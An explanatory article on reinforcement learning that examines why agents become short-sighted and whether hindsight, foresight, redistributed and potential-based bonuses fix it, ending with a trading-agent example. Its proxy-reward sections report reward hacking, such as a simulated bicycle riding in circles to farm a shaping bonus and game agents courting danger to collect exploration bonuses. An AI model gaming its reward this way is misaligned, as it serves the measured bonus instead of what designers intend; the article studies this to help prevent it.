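# Rewarding later outcomes: whether hindsight and forward-looking bonuses prevent short-sighted agents

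## Why an agent can be short-sighted, and how a bonus might help

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use this method to train game players, robot controllers, recommender systems and language models. A common failure is short-sightedness, where the agent collects small immediate rewards and misses larger later ones. For instance, a trading agent can do well from moment to moment but miss the day's trend.

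One remedy is a bonus, an extra reward that depends on what an action leads to later. The designer can measure the later outcome and give the bonus afterwards, or predict the outcome and give the bonus when the agent acts. An agent can be short-sighted for more than one reason, and whether either kind of bonus helps depends on the reason.

### States, rewards and returns

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$ (for a chess program, the position on the board), takes an action $a_t$ (a move) and receives a reward $r_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, sometimes partly by chance. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game.

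The agent's rule of behaviour is its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the last step $T$, with later rewards scaled down:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When $\gamma$ is 1, every reward counts in full, and when it is 0, only the immediate reward counts. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, calls an agent with $\gamma = 0$ "myopic". Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. The horizon is the number of steps ahead whose rewards are included in the sum.

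The value function $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. Under the best policy, it is written $V^*(s)$. An agent with access to $V^*$ could choose the best action by looking only one step ahead, because $r_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$ already includes the rewards expected after that step.

### Take or wait

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, which ends the episode, or wait five steps for a reward of 2. The designer cares about total reward, so the agent should wait.

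Taking has a return of 1 at any discount factor $\gamma$. Waiting has a return of $2\gamma^5$, which exceeds 1 only if $\gamma$ is above $(1/2)^{1/5}$, about 0.871. At $\gamma = 0.95$, waiting has a return of 1.548, so it is the better choice. At $\gamma = 0.5$, its return is 0.0625, so even an agent that has learned its task perfectly will take the reward of 1.

That agent has made no mistake by its own objective, so Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, defines myopia in terms of the discount factor. For any task with finitely many states and actions, there is a threshold above which one policy stays best however close $\gamma$ comes to 1. Denis calls any discount factor below that threshold myopic. The threshold depends on the task. In Denis's example, an agent can stay put and collect a tiny reward $\varepsilon$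 at every step, or walk $H$ steps to a place that pays 1 at every step. Staying is better whenever $\varepsilon > \gamma^H$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a walk of 100 steps, the agent needs a $\gamma$ above about 0.955, so 0.95, which was easily high enough in take-or-wait, is myopic here. With 1,000 steps, it needs a $\gamma$ above about 0.995.

"Myopic" will mean something slightly broader from here on: a policy is myopic if it gives up a larger later gain for a smaller immediate one, judged by the designer's own goal. (A designer who really does want the money quickly has no complaint against an agent that takes the 1.)

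### Three causes of a myopic policy

Setting $\gamma = 0.5$ gives the agent a **short objective**, meaning that training optimizes a return that gives later rewards too little weight, or none. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) gives an example with a chain of ten states, where a small reward lies a couple of moves to the left and going right brings a penalty before a reward. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the best policy always goes right. Halving the discount factor to speed up learning makes the best policy for the new objective very short-sighted in the original task.

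A hard cut-off has the same effect more abruptly. If the objective in take-or-wait stops after three steps, waiting is worth nothing. A cut-off can also harm planning at decision time. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) analyses language-model agents that look only $k$ steps ahead in a task of $H$ steps, and proves that when the decisive rewards lie beyond the lookahead, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $H/(k+1)$.

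Discounting seldom causes short-sightedness in language models, though. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all their training frameworks set $\gamma = 1$, often with a single reward at the end of the episode. A language model trained this way can still be short-sighted for either of two other reasons.

One cause is **lost credit**. The objective counts the later reward in full, but learning fails to connect it with the early action that earned it. Working out which actions earned a reward is called credit assignment. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out that most methods rely on recency, giving most credit to whatever the agent did shortly before the reward, whether or not it was responsible.

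Temporal-difference learning, the classic method, can be slow to pass credit back to earlier decisions. After each step it moves its estimate for the present state a little way towards $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If all estimates in take-or-wait start at zero, only the estimate for the final step changes the first time the agent waits. Each further episode of waiting carries the change back one step, so the original decision to wait gets its first credit in the sixth. With $\gamma = 1$ and each update closing a tenth of the gap, that first credit is two millionths, while the true value is 2. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct such errors grows exponentially with the length of the delay.

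Newer algorithms carry credit back faster and add a second parameter, $\lambda$, that affects how much reaches earlier actions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training language models, reinforces an action according to its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the value function predicted. A common way to estimate the advantage multiplies a surprise $l$ steps later by $(\gamma\lambda)^l$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ in take-or-wait, and the value estimates are still zero, the credit that reaches the decision to wait is $2 \times 0.5^5 = 0.0625$, the same as before, and the update favours taking. But under this agent's objective, waiting is worth twice as much as taking, so accurate value estimates would correct this, whereas at $\gamma = 0.5$ they would only confirm the choice to take.

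The decay is large over long texts. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) considers a model that is rewarded only at the end of its answer. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a usual setting in robot simulations and video games, a token (a word or piece of a word) 100 places before the end receives about 0.6% of the reward. *Information-Time Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that lowering $\lambda$ below 1 in standard PPO substantially hurts performance on long reasoning problems.

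Giving every token the whole reward avoids the decay but doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys language-model agents that take 10 to more than 100 turns of tool use before receiving a single signal of success or failure. The simplest methods give one wrong tool call at turn 3 the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

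An agent that has never waited out the five steps has a different problem. Its data don't include the reward of 2, so no method of assigning credit can trace that reward back to waiting. As Pignatelli and colleagues stress, this is a failure of exploration, and in experiments it is often hard to distinguish from a failure of credit assignment.

The remaining cause is **early measurement**, where the reward is recorded before the later effects occur. Suppose that in take-or-wait the designer records only what happens in the first step, so the training system never receives the later 2. Waiting then scores 0 at every discount factor, including 1. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues, 2021) gives a commercial example. A shop's monthly sales through its recommendations are the product of sales per recommendation,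 recommendations per visit and visits per month. A system that learns from immediate responses can raise the first factor while the other two fall.

Fixing one of these faults may not fix the others. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1 fixes the agent with the short objective, but it doesn't help the agent with $\lambda = 0.5$, whose discount factor was already 1, or correct a reward that leaves out the 2. Better credit assignment only helps the agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ learn sooner that 0.0625 is less than 1. Measuring the reward later can even make credit assignment harder, because it lengthens the delay between an action and its reward.

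### Three ways to use a later outcome

A **hindsight bonus** is an extra reward that the designer computes from an outcome observed, or simulated, after the action. In take-or-wait, the training system runs the five steps, observes the reward of 2, and then adds a bonus $B$ to the reward recorded for the decision to wait. Waiting is now worth $B + 2\gamma^5$, so at $\gamma = 0.5$ it is the better choice for any $B$ above 0.9375. Because the bonus is added at the step where the decision was made, neither the discount nor the delay reduces it. It can also include effects that appear only after the ordinary reward is measured, so in principle it can work against all three faults. However, an outcome five steps later also depends on luck and on what the agent did in between, and the bonus rewards the early action for those as well.

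A **foresight bonus** replaces the observation with a prediction of the action's later usefulness. It is available immediately, which helps when the real outcome takes weeks. In one form, Cheng and colleagues take a guess $h$ at the value function $V^*$, add a share of $\gamma h(s_{t+1})$ to each reward, and shorten the agent's horizon to match. In the extreme case, the agent's discount factor is zero and it receives all of $\gamma h(s_{t+1})$. If $h$ is exactly $V^*$ for $\gamma = 0.95$, waiting immediately earns $0.95 \times 1.629 = 1.548$, so an agent that considers only its next reward chooses to wait.

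The result then depends on the guess. Cheng and colleagues tried two guesses in the ten-state chain, with the agent's discount factor halved. Values computed from a random policy led the agent to the best policy, even though the random policy performs badly, because those values follow the same pattern along the chain as $V^*$. Values computed from a myopic policy failed to lead the agent there. A guess can therefore be wrong about the amounts and still be useful, provided it ranks the states correctly. The failure with the myopic policy is more worrying in practice, since designers often have to learn these values from the behaviour of an existing, short-sighted system.

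**Redistribution** adds no reward at all. It takes the reward that the episode already contains and moves it to the steps that earned it. In RUDDER, Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a model to predict the final return at every step of an episode, and each step receives the change in the prediction. Say that the agent has so far taken and waited equally often, at $\gamma = 1$. Before the choice the prediction is 1.5. Waiting lifts it to 2 and so earns 0.5 immediately; taking lowers it to 1 and earns −0.5. The five idle steps earn nothing. Added to the initial 1.5, which is the same either way, the pieces give back the original 2 and 1. (With an imperfect model they add up to the predicted return, which *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) accordingly treats as only approximately equal to the real one.)

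Because the totals stay the same, so do the best policies, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove. Redistribution directly addresses lost credit, but it can't add an effect that the reward never measured. It also can't lengthen a short objective while keeping the return unchanged. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the 2 is worth only 0.0625 at the moment of decision, so redistribution can move no more than 0.0625 there without changing the return. Moving the full 2 would make the agent wait, but only by changing its objective, which would make the method a bonus.

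The word "hindsight" is used for methods with and without a bonus. Zhang's survey describes hindsight credit assignment, which uses the observed outcome to reweigh past actions without changing the total reward, whereas a hindsight bonus changes it.

### Why every added bonus is a possible proxy

A proxy reward is a measurable reward that stands in for the goal the designer cares about. Reward hacking is getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might learn to take them "even at the cost of losing the game". Such a bonus is tempting because taking pieces is a sensible sign of later success.

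A bonus can just as easily produce the wrong policy in the take-or-wait example. If the immediate reward is 3 instead of 1 and $\gamma$ stays at 1, taking is correct, because waiting yields only 2. But if the agent also gets a hindsight bonus of 2 whenever the delayed 2 arrives, it counts the same gain twice, values waiting at 4, and turns down the 3. This happens even though the bonus measures a real later outcome with perfect accuracy.

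*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. For example, if a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic, then the proxy ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable in this example, even though it leaves out the kitchen. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant.

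The test is strict because a bonus fails if any bad pair of policies exists, even one that training may never come near. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy more loosely, as a reward that correlates with the true one under some ordinary, existing policy. This definition fits most bonuses well. The risk is that training moves the agent away from that policy, and the correlation may then no longer hold.

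*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) notes that adding an arbitrary reward can change which policy is best. The known safe form of bonus adds $\gamma$ times a score of the next state minus the score of the present one, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Any other bonus may correct a short-sighted ranking or spoil a good one, and early results are a poor guide to which has happened. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual course, in which a high proxy reward at first goes along with real quality, but the two diverge under stronger optimisation. An agent that earns a growing bonus may have become more far-sighted or merely better at earning the bonus, and only a separate measurement of the designer's goal can show which.

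## A bicycle that rode in circles, and the rule for harmless bonuses

The standard example of a progress bonus going wrong is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres from the start. The agent had to learn both skills at once, and a bicycle that keeps falling over never gets near the goal, so they added a reward for riding towards the goal. Researchers call this reward shaping, after a technique for training animals.

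The agent received no penalty for riding away from the goal, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Riding in circles earned bonuses because the agent was rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalised for moving away. Suppose the bonus was 1 point for each metre of approach. On each lap of a circle with a 50-metre radius, the bicycle gets 100 metres closer to the goal and then 100 metres further away, so the agent earns 100 points. After ten laps it has earned as much in bonuses as it would by riding all the way to the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more.

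In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. Moving into the goal earns 100, and every other move earns −1. Klassen then adds a bonus of 3 for each move right that doesn't reach the goal. Those moves now earn 2 and moving left still earns −1, so a step right and a step back earn a total of 1. Without discounting, the agent can always earn more by repeating this loop once more before it finishes, so it never finishes.

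This agent loops because it is far-sighted. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, going straight from the left-hand end to the goal is worth about 91 and looping for ever about 11, so the agent goes to the goal. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the figures are about 106 and 501, so it loops. A designer who tried to stop the looping by raising the discount factor would make the problem worse.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

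Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For the bicycle, this could be minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole episode, with the usual discounting, the extra rewards add up to

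$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels against the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ that comes out of the second, and so on along the line. The agent gains each score on arriving in a state and loses it on leaving, with the same discount both times. After $n$ steps only the two ends remain:

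$$\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the episode ends in a state with a score of zero, the first term is zero. If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the scores are bounded. Either way the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best, and the other policies fall short of it by as much as they did before.

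Klassen's slides prove the same thing for single decisions, using Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Under the best policy, Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

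$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\right)\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus added, so the Q-values in that task are $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The bonus subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so it doesn't change the actions' ranking.

In Klassen's row of positions, assigning scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 at the goal, gives the same bonus of 3 for a move right but also a penalty of 3 for a move left. A loop now earns a total reward of −2, as it did without any bonus. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which concerns robot locomotion, describes an ordinary bonus as rewarding the level of $\Phi$ at each moment and a potential-based one as rewarding improvement.

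With discounting, the bonuses can still look odd, because an agent can collect them without moving. If the bicycle's score is minus its distance to the goal and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that stood still 1,000 metres away would receive $0.99 \times (-1000) + 1000 = 10$ points at every step. The discounted sum of 10 points per step for ever is 1,000, and an agent that rides to the goal also collects a discounted total of exactly 1,000, so the bonuses don't favour either behaviour.

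### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that the form is necessary. Any other added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. A bonus that breaks the rule will therefore mislead the agent in some task, though it may do no harm in the task at hand.

In take-or-wait with $\gamma = 0.95$, taking is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.548. A bonus of 0.3 for taking isn't potential-based, because only one of the two choices collects it, but it does no harm here because it raises the value of taking only to 1.3, so the agent still waits. If the delayed reward were 1.5 instead of 2, waiting would be worth 1.161. Waiting would still be the better choice, but the same bonus would make the agent take.

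*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by working out, for a given task, all the reward changes that preserve the best policies. These include more than the potential-based bonuses, but to use the others, a designer has to know how far each action falls short of the best one, which is usually what training is supposed to find out. Potential-based bonuses are useful because the designer can choose the scores without knowing anything about the task, and a bad choice can only waste training time.

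### A dead end with a high score

We can add a third option to take-or-wait, a dead end where the agent earns nothing. The agent can stay there indefinitely, and leaving ends the episode. The designer mistakenly gives the dead end a score of 4 and everything else a score of 0.

Suppose first that the designer gives the agent the discounted score on entry and does nothing afterwards. At $\gamma = 0.95$, entering the dead end earns $0.95 \times 4 = 3.8$, more than the 1.548 from waiting, so the agent enters. Milestone bonuses that the agent keeps whatever happens next work this way.

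The potential-based bonus also gives the agent 3.8 for entering the dead end. If the agent leaves one step later, it receives $0.95 \times 0 - 4 = -4$, which is worth $-3.8$ when discounted to the starting point, so the detour adds nothing overall. Staying longer doesn't help, because each extra step in the dead end gives a bonus of $0.95 \times 4 - 4 = -0.2$. Even if the agent never leaves, these penalties have a total discounted value of $-3.8$, which cancels the entry bonus.

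The cancellation depends on the agent and the bonus using the same discount factor. If the agent uses 0.5 and the bonus uses 0.95, the agent gains 3.8 on entering the dead end but counts the later loss of 4 as only 2. The dead end is then worth 1.8, more than either of the other two options.

| Agent's γ | Bonus | Take | Wait | Dead end | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 1 | 1.548 | 0 | wait |
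| 0.95 | on entry only | 1 | 1.548 | 3.8 | dead end |
| 0.95 | potential-based, γ = 0.95 | 1 | 1.548 | 0 | wait |
| 0.5 | potential-based, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0 | take |
| 0.5 | potential-based, γ = 0.95 | 1 | 0.0625 | 1.8 | dead end |

### What this means for a short-sighted agent

The fourth row of the table matters most for short-sightedness. With matching discount factors, the bonus protects the agent from the designer's mistake about the dead end, but the agent still takes the reward of 1. No choice of scores could change that, because the theorem guarantees that the bonus preserves the best policy for the agent's objective, and under a short objective that policy is myopic. Such a bonus also can't make up for a later effect that the reward never recorded. Lost credit is therefore the only one of the three causes of a myopic policy that the bonus can help with.

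The help can be large there. In the undiscounted take-or-wait task, temporal-difference learning needed six episodes of waiting to give the original decision any credit. Suppose the start and every waiting state have a score of 2, their true value, and the end has a score of 0. The first time the agent takes the reward of 1, it receives $1 + 0 - 2 = -1$. If each update again closes a tenth of the gap, its Q-value for taking falls from 0 to $-0.1$. Every step of waiting earns exactly 0, so a single episode of taking is enough to make the agent prefer waiting.

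The scores in that example are $V^*$, and this choice of potential has a striking property. In the discounted version with the dead end, $V^*$ is 1.548 at the start, 1.629 after one step of waiting, and 0 in the dead end. With the bonus computed at the designer's discount factor of 0.95, the first step pays:

- for waiting, $0 + 0.95 \times 1.629 - 1.548 = 0$
- for taking, $1 + 0 - 1.548 = -0.548$
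- for entering the dead end, $0 + 0 - 1.548 = -1.548$

An agent that looks only at its next reward will therefore wait. In any task, this bonus makes the expected reward zero for a best action and negative for every other action, so an agent with any discount factor has nothing to gain from a bad action.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the case where the agent and the bonus use the same discount factor. Here the agent looks only at its next reward, so its discount factor is 0, while the bonus uses 0.95. When they differ, the result depends entirely on the scores. An accurate $V^*$ corrects the agent's short-sightedness, while a mistaken score of 4 leads it into the dead end. Methods that lower the agent's discount factor while adding predicted value rely on this mismatch.

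A designer who knew $V^*$ wouldn't need to train anything, so Ng and colleagues tested rough estimates of it. In one experiment that Klassen describes, the agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite corner and receives a reward of $-1$ per step. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The estimate of $V^*$ is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. On a 10-by-10 grid, for example, the estimate for the starting corner is $-18/0.8 = -22.5$. The agent learned faster with this estimate as the potential than without shaping, and using half the estimate also helped.

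In a harder version, the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. The potential is calculated as if all five stages take about the same time. An agent that has finished two stages is, on average, halfway through the third, so its potential is minus half the estimated length of the whole trip. This potential also sped up learning, although it contains no information about where the next flag is.

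Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain such gains with the reward horizon, the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. This is different from the horizon of the training objective, which shaping can leave unchanged. With three actions and no randomness, an agent has up to $3^6 = 729$ sequences of actions to compare if the reward horizon is six, but only three if it is one. They prove that a simple algorithm can learn in a time that grows exponentially with the reward horizon but doesn't depend on the total number of states. A good shaping reward shortens the reward horizon, and setting $\Phi = V^*$ makes it one.

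### A bonus that amounts to a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) makes the limits of the method easier to see. It compares two agents that learn Q-values by the same rule from the same experiences. One receives the potential-based bonus. The other receives no bonus, but its starting value for every action in state $s$ is higher than the first agent's by $\Phi(s)$. The paper proves that both agents make exactly the same updates.

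The proof uses the error that drives each update, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$. One agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ as part of the reward. For the other, the same amount enters through the Q-values, with $\gamma\Phi(s')$ in the value of the next state and $-\Phi(s)$ in the value of the present one. The errors are therefore equal, and the two sets of Q-values always differ by $\Phi(s)$. Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, any rule that chooses actions by comparing their Q-values, as nearly all common rules do, treats both agents alike.

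A potential-based bonus is thus a first guess about the value of each state. Experience gradually overwrites that guess, so the bonus can't correct a short-sighted objective. Whatever value the designer guesses for waiting, an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ will eventually learn that waiting is worth 0.0625 to it.

Wiewiora points out, though, that in tasks where the agent must reach a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to first reach it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic starting values and no randomness, that time grows only polynomially. So a bonus that provably preserves the best policy may still keep the agent from finding it in any reasonable time.

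Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial Q-values and the task's own rewards, and they derive how a simple shift of the potential can improve it. Adding a constant $c$ to every state's potential doesn't change the differences between states, but it lowers each bonus by $(1-\gamma)c$.

This matters for the bicycle that earned 10 points a step for standing still. If all its Q-values start at zero, the first action it tries looks good whatever it is, and a greedy agent may keep repeating it. Adding 1,000 to every score reduces the reward for standing still at the starting point to zero. Moving closer from there now earns a positive reward and moving away a negative one, which is presumably what the designer intended.

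### Episodes that stop early and scores that change

The sum of the bonuses left a term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ for the final state, so the agent keeps part of that state's score unless the score is zero. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that this problem is common in practice, because training usually stops episodes after a fixed number of steps to save computation.

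Suppose training stops every episode of the dead-end task after 18 steps. An agent that enters the dead end and stays there until the episode ends avoids the deduction of 4 for leaving. Its total is $4 \times 0.95^{18} = 1.589$, which is more than it gets for waiting. With a limit of 19 steps, the total would be 1.509, and waiting would be better. The remedy is to set the last state's score to zero, wherever the agent is, so that the agent loses the remaining bonus when the episode ends.

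A designer may want to revise the scores during training as better estimates come in, or learn them along with the policy. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if the bonus is $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$, where each state's score is the one in force when the agent arrived there. Suppose the dead end scores 4 when the agent enters, and the designer corrects the score to 1 before the agent leaves. The rule still subtracts 4 when the agent leaves. If it subtracted only the new score, the agent would keep $3.8 - 0.95 = 2.85$ and learn that the dead end is better than waiting.

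### The attempt to make any bonus safe

People often find it easier to say which actions they approve of than to score every state. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed in 2015 to convert any such advice into potential-based form. Let $A(s,a)$ be the reward that the adviser would like to give for action $a$ in state $s$. While the agent learns its task, it also learns a potential for each pair of state and action, aiming for

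$$\Phi(s,a) = -A(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a')$$

Rearranged, this is $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a) = A(s,a)$. Once the agent has learned the potential, the potential-based bonus is exactly the advice.

That sounds too good to be true, since it would also apply to advice that sends a bicycle round in circles. Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. When the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the cancellation leaves $-\Phi(s,a)$, which differs between actions, so the agent must correct for it before comparing them. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that the correction was the potential's initial value, so starting the potential at zero would make it unnecessary. This is right only for the first action. At step $t$ the remaining term is $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, which depends on the potential's current value, and that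 is no longer zero.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a grid of four squares. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and an adviser also gave 1 for each move away from it. The agent using the original conversion never settled on the shortest path, even when it explored more. The original experiments had used only good advice, so they could not have revealed the fault.

Adding back the current potential restored the guarantee, and the agent found the shortest path despite the bad adviser. But when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Helpful advice makes the potential more and more negative during training, so the agent adds back less than went into its earlier bonuses. This biases it against the actions the adviser recommended.

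Their own remedy, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the task and, separately, learns $\Phi$ from the advice. It picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) - \xi\Phi(s,a)$, where the weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes. $\Phi$ is subtracted because it is negative for good advice. PIES found the shortest path with the bad adviser. With good advice, it sped up learning on a 20-by-20 grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

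The guarantee comes from switching the advice off, and the designer has to decide when. On the four-square grid, the best setting phased out the bad advice over five episodes and the good advice over fifty. Behboudian and colleagues could choose these settings because they knew which advice was good. A designer who isn't sure can't set the schedule this way. The guarantee also doesn't hold if training ends before the advice's weight reaches zero.

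### Harmless but unhelpful bonuses

All of these tests used small problems. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the safe methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are so rare that an agent hardly ever finds one by accident. Agents usually need an exploration bonus to make any progress, and a common one rewards them for reaching unfamiliar states. Just as the bicycle collected its bonus by riding in circles, agents collect this one by taking pointless risks around the game's skulls, because danger keeps producing unfamiliar states.

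Forbes and colleagues compared the plain exploration bonus, which can change the best policy, with three methods that in theory preserve it. The first is PIES. The second adds the bonus during the episode and subtracts the total at the last step, and the third subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay. None of the three did better than the plain bonus.

Long episodes are a problem for cancelling bonuses at the end, probably because the final penalty has to be so large. It must equal the bonus after discounting, so at $\gamma = 0.99$, cancelling a bonus of 1 from 1,000 steps earlier takes a penalty of about 23,000. An agent that receives small bonuses for most of an episode and then an enormous penalty has a very noisy signal to learn from.

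Their alternative, ADOPS, uses bonuses that the theorem allows even though they are not potential-based. Potential-based methods make the total bonus the same whatever the agent does. But to preserve the best policies, it is enough that every best action stays best and every worse action stays worse. So ADOPS changes the bonus only where the bonus would otherwise change which actions are best.

ADOPS would cut the dead end's entry bonus from 3.8 to just under 1.548, the value of waiting. The agent would still have a strong incentive to look inside while exploring, but waiting would remain slightly better. A potential-based bonus would reduce the total for the detour to zero. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, ADOPS outperformed the plain exploration bonus and the three earlier methods.

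The proof assumes that ADOPS has the true action values, but in practice it uses the agent's own estimates. An agent that hasn't yet discovered the reward for waiting would estimate the best available value as 1, and ADOPS would then protect the choice to take rather than the choice to wait. Like every method in this family, ADOPS also preserves the ranking under the agent's own objective, so if that objective's discount factor is too low, it will preserve a myopic policy.

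Modern training systems also break some of the assumptions behind the proofs. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods whose rewards change during training, and examines when their guarantees still hold in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks estimate the values. One difficulty is the replay buffer, a store of past experience that the agent learns from repeatedly. If the buffer holds an entry bonus of 3.8 from when the dead end scored 4, but the penalty for leaving later is based on a revised score of 1, the two no longer cancel. Rescaling rewards during training can cause the same problem, because the bonus and the penalty may end up on different scales. Bahrpeyma considers it an open question how quickly a designer can revise the scores without making learning unstable.

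## A trading agent paid for later price moves

*DeepScalper* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2022) gives a trading agent a bonus during training when the price moves in its favour over the next few hours. This is meant to stop the agent from missing the day's trend while it chases small price changes. The bonus doesn't follow the potential-based rule, so it can change which policy is best.

The agent trades futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Once a minute, it can do nothing or place an order, choosing the quantity and price. It can go long, which makes money if the price rises, or short, which makes money if the price falls. It holds at most 50 units and closes its position at the end of every trading day. Its inputs include recent prices, the orders waiting in the market, its own position and cash, and the time remaining. A neural network estimates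 the Q-values of the possible prices and quantities.

### The reward and the bonus

The ordinary reward is the profit or loss over the next minute, minus a fee for any trade:

$$r_t = (p_{t+1} - p_t)\,pos_t - \delta\,p_t\,|pos_t - pos_{t-1}|$$

Here $p_t$ is the price at minute $t$, $pos_t$ is the number of units the agent holds (negative if it is short), and $\delta$ is the fee rate. If the agent buys two units at 4,000 and the price then rises by 3, it makes 6 before fees. It pays about 0.18 in fees at a rate of 0.0023%, which is the rate Sun and colleagues used for stock index futures.

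According to Sun and colleagues, agents trained on this reward pay too much attention to short-term fluctuations. They give the example of a trader who buys, sells a little later at a profit and feels pleased. The price then keeps climbing, and the trader has missed most of the rise. They wanted training to judge each decision by its long-term result as well as its immediate one, so they added a hindsight bonus:

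$$w\,(p_{t+h} - p_t)\,pos_t$$

The horizon $h$ is the number of minutes to look ahead, and $w$ is the weight of the bonus. With $h = 180$ and $w = 0.1$, an agent that is long one unit gets an extra 2 if the price is 20 higher three hours later, and loses 2 if it is 20 lower. The bonus doesn't depend on the price in between.

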